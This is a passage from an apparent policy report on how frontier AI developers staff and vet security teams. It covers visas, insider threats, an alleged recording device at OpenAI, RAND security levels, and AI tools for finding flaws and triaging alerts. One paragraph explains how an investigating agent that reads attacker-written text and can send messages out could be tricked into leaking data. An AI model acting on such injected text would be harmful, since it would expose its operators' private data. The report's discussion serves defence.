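Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had this power. It normally uses such letters to require licences for dealings with particular parties, such as those that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Just Security called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Mayer Brown notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also reported concern among developers about the government's willingness to intervene.

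The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls and published no criteria for doing so. A foreign security engineer considering a job at any frontier AI developer has to consider that the department could send a letter barring her from part of the work. A US citizen with the same skills doesn't face that risk, so a cautious hiring manager might prefer the citizen even where the law forbids that preference.

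### Visas

A specialist who lives abroad also needs permission to work in the United States. The H-1B visa, the usual route for skilled workers, has an annual cap, and companies enter candidates in a lottery for jobs that start in October. A company that finds the right person in June may have to wait more than a year. Someone who already has an H-1B at another company can usually move without entering the lottery again.

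Fees would be a smaller obstacle for a rich developer. Rahman reports that a judge blocked a $100,000 charge on certain H-1B petitions, and that the administration has separately proposed one of $103,265. The proposed fee is about a quarter of the top annual salary in Anthropic's security pay range, and much less than the equity in a typical senior offer. Uncertainty about the rules may deter more people than the fees do. The blocked charge came from a September 2025 proclamation, and the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026) followed almost exactly a year later.

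The administration also wants to end the 60-day period that visa holders have to find another job after losing one. Without that period, a specialist on a visa who joined an AI developer and then failed its security vetting might have to leave the country at once, so she would have good reason to stay with an employer that had already vetted her. But the government has also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other companies from a programme that many foreign workers need for a green card, which could make their engineers more willing to change jobs.

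Anthropic has warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". According to Rahman, the government approved H-1B status for 219 Anthropic workers between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. That is about 4% of its current staff of 5,300, but some of the 219 may have left, and other employees hold different types of visa.

Federal policy on foreign talent is inconsistent. In August 2026 the White House published a science strategy that favours attracting and keeping top foreign specialists in fields critical to national security. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, contrasts this with the 2025 National Security Strategy, according to which global talent undercuts American workers. In October the conservative-led group Humans First proposed visa restrictions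 as part of its AI platform, according to Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

### False applicants and the limits of private vetting

An AI developer has to establish who a candidate is before it can judge the candidate's loyalty. Constantin reports that Anthropic disclosed, in the documents for its share offering, that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. The passage includes no number and no information about who sent the applicants, some of whom may have wanted only a salary.

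A background check can miss an applicant who uses a stolen identity. In 2024 KnowBe4, a US security-training company, discovered that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen American identity. He had passed video interviews, and the background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 caught him when his new laptop began loading malicious software. Meeting candidates in person makes this fraud harder, but it also makes remote hiring slower and more expensive.

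In January 2026 DCSA warned that foreign intelligence services were using résumés and other routine business contacts to get at sensitive technology (Ouellette, 2026, *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application*). Résumés made up a significant share of the attempts that defence contractors reported. Recruiters and hiring managers therefore need some counterintelligence training too, and someone on the security team has to provide it and investigate what they report.

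Private employers face limits on vetting that intelligence agencies don't. The CIA and NSA routinely give applicants lie-detector tests, but a 1988 federal law bars most companies from doing so. In California, an employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate must describe the inquiry, get her written permission and tell her she can have a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

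Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the evidence and give the company a recommendation about access. This would protect sources and save companies from building their own small intelligence services. But a candidate who never sees the evidence can't correct mistakes in it, such as being confused with someone of the same name. If a developer rejects an experienced investigator for reasons it can't explain, her former colleagues may be less willing to apply.

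Vetting need not be equally strict for everyone. Just Security recommends checks of immigration status and official watch lists for most staff, and a review of foreign contacts for those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities. The few people who could move model weights or disable safeguards would get the strictest vetting, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring. The SL5 Standard takes a similar approach.

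Senior security staff are likely to be in the group that gets the strictest vetting, because investigating a theft or repairing a protected system often requires wide access. Their vetting would therefore take the longest, although they are already the hardest staff for the developer to find.

### The listening device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer who had passed any checks the company made when it hired him in July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco where people often discussed research, product plans and dealings with government. Staff found the device on 30 September in a USB port behind a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there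 for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

Prosecutors rely partly on security footage that allegedly shows the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), they also allege that he entered on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. They say that on the same day security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere and found a similar recorder with his wallet and identity card.

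The OpenAI employee accused of placing a recording device is charged with trying to intercept conversations, not espionage, and his lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment. OpenAI dismissed him and found no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). It also claimed to have evidence that he planned to hide more devices.

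If the allegations are true, vetting at hiring failed, but later safeguards worked within days. Those safeguards needed people who could search a room, recognise a recorder and compare footage with access rights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach. Such controls would apply to every employee, but some officials drew attention to this engineer's nationality. Attorney General Todd Blanche, for example, described the case as an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal OpenAI's communications.

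### Should only citizens work near the weights?

According to Just Security, the technology news site The Information reported that US administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at US developers from frontier models. This would be a much broader restriction than any now in force. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026.

There is a reasonable security argument for restricting at least the most sensitive jobs. A foreign government can threaten an employee's parents if they still live under its control. American investigators can check someone's background far more easily in Ohio than in Chengdu. And only citizens can get the clearances needed to act on classified warnings.

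Opponents answer that the United States leads in AI partly because it attracts foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, in July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Another study found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. If American companies excluded these researchers, China would be willing to hire many of them.

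Those figures are for researchers, and AI developers don't publish the equivalent for their security teams. Immigrants hold roughly a quarter of US computing and mathematical jobs, and many of those immigrants are citizens. If security teams resemble that wider workforce, a citizen-only rule would exclude a smaller share of security staff than of researchers.

Citizenship is also an unreliable sign of loyalty. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were American-born counterintelligence officers with clearances, and both spied for Moscow for years. Ames passed two lie-detector tests during that time. US rules on military technology already allow some employers to consider conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there, instead of nationality alone. This is fairer, but an immigrant who phones her parents abroad every week will still have more contacts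 to explain than a colleague whose family lives nearby.

Both sides can be right about the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer employs 600 US citizens, of whom one in 10,000 is a spy, and 400 foreigners, of whom one in 1,000 is. The expected number of spies is 0.06 among the citizens and 0.4 among the foreigners. Dismissing all the foreigners would remove 87% of the expected spies, but the company would lose about 1,000 honest people for every spy. The benefit would also shrink if foreign services responded by recruiting more Americans.

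How much a citizen-only rule hampers hiring therefore depends mainly on how many jobs it covers. RAND suggested letting 20 people copy the weights, and a large developer could probably fill 20 such posts with citizens, if a law or contract allowed it to require citizenship. A rule for the whole security team would hamper hiring much more. Former CIA and FBI officers would still qualify, but veterans of Britain's GCHQ or Israel's Unit 8200, which do similar work to the NSA, would not unless they had become American citizens. A developer looking for ten people who have faced state attackers would lose some of the few candidates it could find.

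## How fast have security teams grown, and does the growth match the protection called for?

AI developers have kept adding specialists despite these restrictions. Ma reports the best public counts, which Reuters compiled in November 2026 from Revelio Labs' workforce data.

| Counterintelligence hires | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | No figure | 9 | 22 |

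Both companies more than doubled their hiring in a year. If they kept the same pace through December, Anthropic would make about 38 such hires in 2026 and OpenAI about 25. But these are yearly hires in one specialty, not the size of either company's security team.

### What the hiring counts leave out

Anthropic's yearly figures add up to 56 hires. Some of them may have left since, and the team may include people hired before 2024, so even the counterintelligence team could be larger or smaller than 56. Most security staff presumably do other work, such as securing cloud systems or responding to intrusions, and the figures don't include them.

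It is also unclear which jobs Revelio counts as counterintelligence. One vacancy Ma gives as an example is for a threat intelligence engineer at Anthropic, who tracks hacking groups and may never interview colleagues. A narrower definition would lower the counts. But the 2026 figures could be too low, because workforce data firms rely heavily on public career profiles. A former CIA officer may not have one, and someone who joined in October may not have updated theirs yet.

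Anthropic as a whole was growing quickly too. According to Contrary Research, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that its staff had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year. By the time it listed its shares two years later, it had about 5,300. The nine counterintelligence hires in 2024 equalled about 1.4% of the first increase, and the 47 hires in 2025 and 2026 equalled about 1.1% of the second. The difference between these percentages means little, because the periods don't match exactly and companies also hire to replace people who leave. Counterintelligence hiring seems to have grown roughly in step with the company, so the rise from 9 to 33 is weak evidence that Anthropic gives this work a higher priority than it used to.

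Still, Anthropic's 56 hires are many more than the ten people with experience of state attackers that RAND wanted on an SL4 team. If just one in five hires had that experience and stayed, Anthropic would have eleven such people, and OpenAI, which made 31 hires over two years, would have six. But RAND also wanted people who had worked on the attacking side, and someone who has spent a career catching spies may never have broken into a network. Anthropic may well have enough people to meet this requirement, but the hiring counts aren't enough to confirm it.

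### Security's share of staff

None of the five developers seems to publish the size of its security team. Constantin relays statements that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Financial Times, but neither included a number. OpenAI said it treated protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance, and Anthropic listed strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

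It isn't obvious which security staff to count for Google DeepMind and Meta. Google's central security teams presumably protect DeepMind along with the rest of the company, and Meta's presumably do the same for its AI lab. Counting only the AI division's own security staff would miss many of the people who protect it, but a company-wide count would include people who protect advertising systems.

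Anthropic is the exception, because it has published an expected percentage. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, included a security standard called ASL-3, part of Anthropic's own scale of AI Safety Levels. Anthropic expected this standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work".

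That was an expectation about resources, not a promise to hire. "Security-adjacent" could also cover people who are not strictly security staff, such as an engineer who builds access controls into research software. The bottom of the range matches the 5% that RAND set for SL3.

ASL-3 covered criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies, and states that attack many targets at once with familiar techniques. It excluded the attackers who make senior hiring hard, namely state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. In the same month, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), the standard's coverage of insiders was also narrowed. The company no longer had to stop employees who could access the systems that process the weights, or anyone a state had recruited. The 5–10% estimate was therefore for a company that did not yet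 have to stop the people best placed to steal its models.

Anthropic was already planning for some of those people in October 2024, when it described an in-house team with expertise in insider risk and defence against advanced persistent threats, and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. The later rise in counterintelligence hiring fits that plan.

### What 5% or 10% would mean at Anthropic

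Applied to Anthropic's total staff, the percentages imply that the company's need for security staff has grown quickly. Contrary Research gives 1,097 employees for 2025, and Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) gives roughly 5,000 for June 2026. Neither is an official count, and the 2025 figure probably dates from early in the year.

| Date | Total staff | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 950 | 48 | 95 |
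| 2025 | 1,097 | 55 | 110 |
| June 2026 | About 5,000 | 250 | 500 |
| November 2026 | About 5,300 | 265 | 530 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages and are not estimates of Anthropic's actual security staff. A team that stayed at 5% from November 2024 to November 2026 would have grown by about 217 people, or nine a month. At 10%, it would have grown by 435, or 18 a month. Counterintelligence hires could account for at most 47 of the people added in those two years. Even at 5%, Anthropic would have needed about 170 more people from other specialties, and there is no public data on whether it hired them.

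A company that hires nine security staff a month will have many vacancies even when recruitment is going well. If each search takes six months, it has 54 searches under way at any time. Junior posts should fill faster, but steady growth would still put dozens of security adverts on the careers page, so they don't show that the company is failing to find people. A post can also stay open because the company is choosy. Amodei said that Anthropic slowed its hiring after the rapid growth of 2024 to maintain quality.

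### Does Anthropic still use the percentage?

The 5–10% share of staff may no longer guide Anthropic's hiring, because the company completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, asks developers to make a strong case that their models are safe instead of tying its requirements to numbered levels. Anthropic still says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but its description of them doesn't include a share of staff. The protections it lists are filters on dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass those filters, tests for weaknesses and "a number of noteworthy security controls".

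The rewrite also changed what Anthropic has to do as its models become more capable. Under the May 2025 version, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have required, at a minimum, protection against theft by states. Anthropic now recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry once models can automate AI research, but says it can't commit to following that recommendation on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their protection while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. It has made separate commitments for cases where it can be confident its competitors are doing the same.

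A firm requirement would have given Anthropic a deadline for assembling a team that could resist attacks by states. Without that deadline, the company can more easily leave a hard-to-fill post empty. So far, though, its counterintelligence hiring has increased, and it grew fastest in the year the policy was rewritten. The spying attempts of the past two years are probably a stronger motive for this hiring than the policy was.

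### What job adverts add

Job adverts could in principle show whether security gets a growing share of recruitment. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed roles advertised by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of "go-to-market" roles, which involve selling AI or helping customers adopt it, had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

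Denain and Hutcheson give no figure for security roles, but their other numbers allow a rough estimate. OpenAI had 21 open roles for its chip programme, which they put at 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 open roles in total. If 5% of those were in security, OpenAI was advertising about 35 security roles, though the real number could be well above or below that.

They also warn against using job adverts to measure team size. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet.

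Security's share of job adverts can also mislead because the total number of adverts changes. A developer with 350 open roles, 6% of them in security, is advertising 21 security jobs. If it has 700 open roles a year later and 5% are in security, it is advertising 35, even though the share has fallen. So the boom in sales recruitment doesn't by itself mean that developers are neglecting security.

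Hiring outside security gives security staff more to protect. Nearly half of the open sales roles at both companies were outside the United States, mostly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. A salesperson in Tokyo shouldn't be able to copy the model weights, but she has a company laptop, access to internal messages and an office that must be secured. OpenAI was also recruiting for 15 roles on a consumer device and seven in robotics. Like its chips, these projects involve designs and suppliers that a foreign intelligence service might target. OpenAI's security workload may therefore be growing faster than its staff.

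### Where do the developers stand on RAND's scale?

Developers disclose little about their security levels, so most estimates come from outsiders. In *Security*, a talk published in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. A few very advanced ones might have started on some SL4 measures, and some were at a much lower level. She stressed that this was her own estimate. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, which then had around 40 members from across the industry, she probably knew more than most outsiders. She was also urging developers to move faster, and thought the effort was about three years late.

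In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025), Delaney and Acharya considered it impossible to say exactly where each company stood, but they found one statement by a developer. Google wrote in the model card for Gemini 2.5, the document describing that model, that it had "been aligned with RAND SL2". That level is surprisingly low for a company that, according to Thiergart, most people regard as a leader in security. Google may have claimed only what it was sure it could defend in public, and being "aligned" with a level is not the same as passing an independent test of it.

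In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic said its measures protected model weights against non-state attackers. The measures included limits on how much data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The aim of protecting against non-state attackers is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale.

A more recent outside estimate, from the spring 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is slightly higher than Thiergart's. It puts frontier developers broadly at SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. For example, Anthropic allows only approved software to run on some systems, a measure RAND placed at SL4. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it enforces the limit through the network, while SL4 requires enforcement by hardware. The essay finds some evidence that OpenAI is taking similar steps, though OpenAI has published less detail.

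The same essay lists three lapses at Anthropic that suggest even SL3 may be too high a rating. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's access, on the day the company began a limited release. None of these incidents involved stolen weights. But RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company can have several SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3 because of a basic mistake.

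If both outside estimates are right, developers improved by less than one level in about a year. The difference could also be a matter of opinion, because neither estimate is based on an inspection of the companies' systems. A job candidate or a government can learn very little about any one developer from an average for "most developers".

### Anthropic's progress since then

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes security goals and reports its progress towards them. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to goals that it completed or changed. One project tested how the company's main work would go under what it called "extreme security practices". The plan was to simulate isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security on a very small scale.

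In April 2026, Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of this project by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September to free resources for a broader security upgrade. After early discussions, the company was also sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought someone might have developed powerful AI.

By October the company was more optimistic. It had built prototype environments to see how much productivity researchers would lose, listed the controls it would need and begun to put them into production. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on the physical controls because it had prioritised other work. Its prototypes and early deployments were still far from a complete defence against states.

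A second project addressed attackers who might secretly modify a model instead of stealing it. Anthropic built a system that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, and the company now attaches a digital signature to all of its internal model traffic. This work is security research, but a count of counterintelligence staff would probably not include the engineers who did it.

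Outsiders can't check how much of the remaining work Anthropic has done. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) leaves out some details to avoid revealing too much to attackers about the company's current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so a foreign intelligence service with one spy on the staff could know more about the company's security plans than any outside researcher.

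### Why headcount is a weak measure of protection

Some of the work towards SL4 and SL5, such as getting security features designed into chips, takes years however many people a company hires. Delaney and Acharya argue that good security can't be bought quickly, because someone has to ensure that every hardware component and software supplier meets strict requirements. A larger team can check more suppliers at once, but it still has to wait for them to fix the problems it finds.

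Researchers also have to change how they work. In its isolated-network project, Anthropic spent most of its effort measuring how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff what they need from a more secure workplace before introducing tighter rules. If the rules stop researchers from doing their jobs, they will ask for exceptions. Each exception could give attackers a way in, so doubling the size of the security team won't help much if executives grant every request.

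The mix of skills can matter more than the total. Imagine two developers with 2,000 employees each, so that RAND's 5% comes to 100 security staff. The first has 150 security staff, but only one has faced a state attacker. The second has 100, including twelve with experience of state operations, some as attackers and some as defenders. Only the second meets RAND's SL4 requirement for experience. If the first hired ten more cloud engineers, it would still lack anyone who could recognise the early signs of most state operations.

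Experts can't replace generalists either. Preventing Anthropic's three lapses would have taken careful checks on published material and contractors' access, not experience with foreign intelligence services. A developer that hired 33 counterintelligence experts but neglected such routine work would still be prone to embarrassing lapses.

Adding security staff can increase the risk. In Nevo's example, 50 employees have access to the weights and each has a 2% chance of leaking them, so the chance that nobody leaks is about 36%. If ten equally reliable security staff get the same access, it falls to about 30%. To offset this, the new staff have to make everyone less likely to leak. If their monitoring cut each person's risk to 1%, the chance that nobody leaks would rise to about 55%.

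A count of security employees also leaves out people who work for other companies, who can add a lot of protection. RAND wanted outside red teams at SL3 and SL4, and a developer may call in an incident-response firm after a break-in. Contractors can also weaken security, as Anthropic found in April, and counts of total staff leave them out too.

Sizing security teams as a percentage of staff is also a problem at companies that earn a lot of money with few people. Mentat notes that Google had about 32,000 employees when its yearly revenue passed $30 billion, whereas Anthropic reached similar revenue with roughly 5,000. The 5% rule would give Google 1,600 security staff and Anthropic 250. Anthropic has fewer employees for a foreign intelligence service to recruit and fewer laptops to protect, but its smaller staff doesn't make its model weights less valuable.

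### Is a lack of people what keeps developers below SL4?

There is decent evidence that developers had not reached SL4 by spring 2026. Both outside estimates put them lower, and the published statements by Google and Anthropic, though older, are consistent with this. Counterintelligence hiring has grown quickly at two of the five companies, but without figures for the rest of their security teams, it is impossible to say whether total security headcount has kept up with RAND's 5%, let alone with what SL4 requires.

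RAND's other threshold, a team of about 100 for SL4, is probably not the obstacle at Anthropic, which would pass it with under 2% of its staff in security. If the company met its own expectation of at least 5%, it would have more than twice RAND's number, and any staffing gap would be in particular skills, such as finding unknown software flaws or auditing firmware. The Revelio data don't cover those skills.

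Anthropic's change of plan in May is the best clue to what was scarce. The company delayed one security project to speed up another, and later put off the physical controls too. A funding round in February had valued it at $380 billion, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, so it was probably short of something other than cash. That could have been senior engineers' time, in which case faster hiring would have helped, or it could have been managers' attention or researchers' willingness to put up with several disruptive changes at once. Anthropic said only that it wanted to focus "the relevant resources" on the broader upgrade.

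Much less is known about the other developers. OpenAI's counterintelligence hiring has grown at about the same rate as Anthropic's, but OpenAI has published less about its security measures. There are no comparable hiring counts for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's disclosures make it the easiest company to criticise, but a developer that publishes nothing about its lapses or delayed projects may be in a worse position.

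Developers could make the gap easier to judge without helping attackers much. A foreign intelligence service might use a list of security staff by specialty to find a company's weaknesses, but a single percentage, like the one Anthropic published in 2025, would reveal little. If a company published that percentage every year with an outside assessment of its security level, governments and investors could at least see whether the two were rising together.

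## Can AI developers manage with fewer senior specialists?

A developer that can't hire enough senior security staff can try using AI models, paying outside firms, sharing the work with competitors, asking the government for help, or training engineers it already employs. Each option suits some jobs better than others, and most create extra work for the developer's existing senior staff.

### AI models that find software flaws

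RAND wanted an SL4 team to include top experts at finding zero-days, and AI models can now do much of that searching. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in their software. By late May the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

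Anthropic also scans open-source software, which much of its own infrastructure relies on. It publishes a running count of what happens to the findings (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087, including 3,225 without outside review |
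| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

About 28,000 findings had reached neither an outside reviewer nor a maintainer. Anthropic has hired six firms to review findings but still calls human review "the rate limiting step". Because of limited capacity, it has not yet reported some confirmed flaws. It could presumably afford more firms, so the backlog suggests that good reviewers are hard to find. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

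Critics think the project has achieved much less. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The lower number covers findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 also include fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026). The broader count was 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so it rose by 208 in about two months, while the models produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

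Someone also has to decide which flaws matter. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. A team that accepted Claude's ratings would treat almost everything as urgent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck. To judge severity, a reviewer has to know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and what else would stop the attack.

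An AI developer can fix its own code much faster than volunteers can fix open-source projects. In the first three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, users of the tool patched more than 2,100 flaws, which Anthropic attributes largely to companies fixing their own code. A developer therefore probably needs fewer people to search for flaws in its own software than RAND expected in 2024. It still depends on chip makers to fix the firmware in its AI chips, and may not be allowed to see that code. It also needs engineers who can design a system so that one undiscovered flaw isn't enough to let an attacker steal the weights.

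### How much time AI saves in detection

Detection staff spend much of their time on alerts that turn out to be harmless. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built during 14 months in a university's security operations centre, the team that monitors its networks. The assistant gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, and an analyst makes the decision. It saved its heaviest users an estimated 30–50% of their time on each case, a figure that relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

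Microsoft found a larger effect on a narrower task, sorting emails that users had reported as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent that the company sells. Analysts who had the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those who didn't, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate.

Experts may gain less from AI than other analysts. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which analysts worked 22–26% faster with AI, but experts were about 26% slower on one response task. The paper also models a large company's operations centre that gets 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 need an analyst's attention. The table calculates each group's daily hours from the paper's assumptions, which are based on professional experience, and applies the paper's 25%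 time saving.

| Analysts | Years of experience | Hours of work a day | Hours saved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 0–2 | 34.8 | 8.7 |
| Middle level | 3–5 | 29.5 | 7.4 |
| Senior | 6 or more | 4.5 | 1.1 |

AI would save about 17 hours of work a day in this example, but only about one of those hours would be senior analysts' time. The model also leaves out critical incidents, which a separate team handles and which would presumably include a suspected state intrusion. An AI developer could therefore need fewer people for round-the-clock monitoring but just as many who have faced state attackers.

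None of these studies measured whether AI helps catch an intruder who is trying to look harmless. Over-reliance on AI was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which draws on a study of 25 security operations staff. In Microsoft's trial, analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. This is only partly reassuring, because a state attacker benefits when an analyst wrongly accepts a verdict that something is safe.

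The assistant also needs protection. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) warns against giving one AI agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that investigates intrusions needs the first two, because it reads company logs and text that attackers may have written. If it can also send messages out, an attacker might trick it into leaking what it has read. Banstola and colleagues ran their assistant on the university's own hardware and gave it read-only tools. At an AI developer, a senior engineer would have to set such limits and check that they hold.

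### AI also helps attackers

State attackers use AI models too. Meserole, who runs the industry body Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack, from studying a target to taking its data. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Defenders then have less time to install a fix, so they need people who can make risky changes to important systems quickly.

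Attackers' use of AI could raise the level of skill developers need. If AI lets criminal groups do some of what RAND thought only states could do, a developer will need some of its SL4 skills against many more attackers.

AI developers have one advantage over other targets because they can use their own newest models before anyone outside the company can. Anthropic was scanning software for flaws with Mythos Preview while attackers had only older models, unless they had stolen access. Anthropic expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon, so the head start may be short. Finding software flaws faster also doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from bribing a researcher.

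### What outside firms and cloud providers can do

Outside firms are most useful for work that a developer needs only occasionally, such as attack exercises, hardware inspections and responses to serious break-ins. Suppose each of five developers wants two attack exercises a year, and each exercise takes a team of four experts six weeks. Two outside teams, or eight people, could do all ten exercises with time to spare. If every developer employed its own team, they would need 20 people in total, and each team would get less practice.

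Using outside firms reduces the number of specialists needed only because developers share them. These firms recruit from the same small pool, so a developer that contracts four of a firm's experts full-time hasn't reduced demand. Contractors are also poorly suited to some jobs. An insider risk investigator, for example, needs to know what normal behaviour looks like at the company, which is hard to learn on a six-week contract.

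Cloud providers can replace more of the permanent staff. A developer that rents computing power doesn't have to hire data centre guards or server technicians, and a large provider has its own specialists in firmware and networks. The developer still has to set up its cloud accounts securely, control who can reach the weights, watch its own employees and protect its offices.

Every supplier also gives attackers another way in. The eight experts in the example would know the weaknesses of five developers, so a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit one of them before approaching any developer's employees. A cloud technician may have physical access to the machines that hold the weights, and a supplier's software may have a permanent connection to the developer's network. In August 2026, incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro,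 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*).

A developer therefore needs at least a few senior people to choose and supervise its suppliers. They have to decide how much access each supplier gets, and whether a clean test result is due to good defences or poor testing. A company that has never employed anyone with experience of attack exercises would find such a result hard to interpret.

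### Will the new auditors need the same people?

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) The six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

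It isn't clear who the auditors will be. How much they compete for security specialists depends on what they examine. To monitor model safety, they mainly need people who can test how models behave. But the accord also covers "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and protection against unintended access to systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). To check such controls properly, auditors need people who can tell whether an intruder or a dishonest employee could get round them.

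The deadline leaves no time to train anyone. Many employers take six months or longer to fill a senior security post, so existing firms will probably do the audits, perhaps including some that already test AI developers' defences. A firm that helped to design a company's controls would be a poor choice to audit them, which leaves fewer suitable firms.

The audits may need few specialists. If each of the six audits took three senior security specialists two months a year, together they would take 36 months of work a year, or three full-time specialists. By comparison, five developers would together need 50 people with experience of state attackers at SL4. The audits would also take up time from the companies' own senior staff, who would have to explain their systems and fix whatever the auditors found.

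### Sharing experts with competitors

Developers can also divide work among themselves. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The forum has also put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations, and it publishes guidance on good practice.

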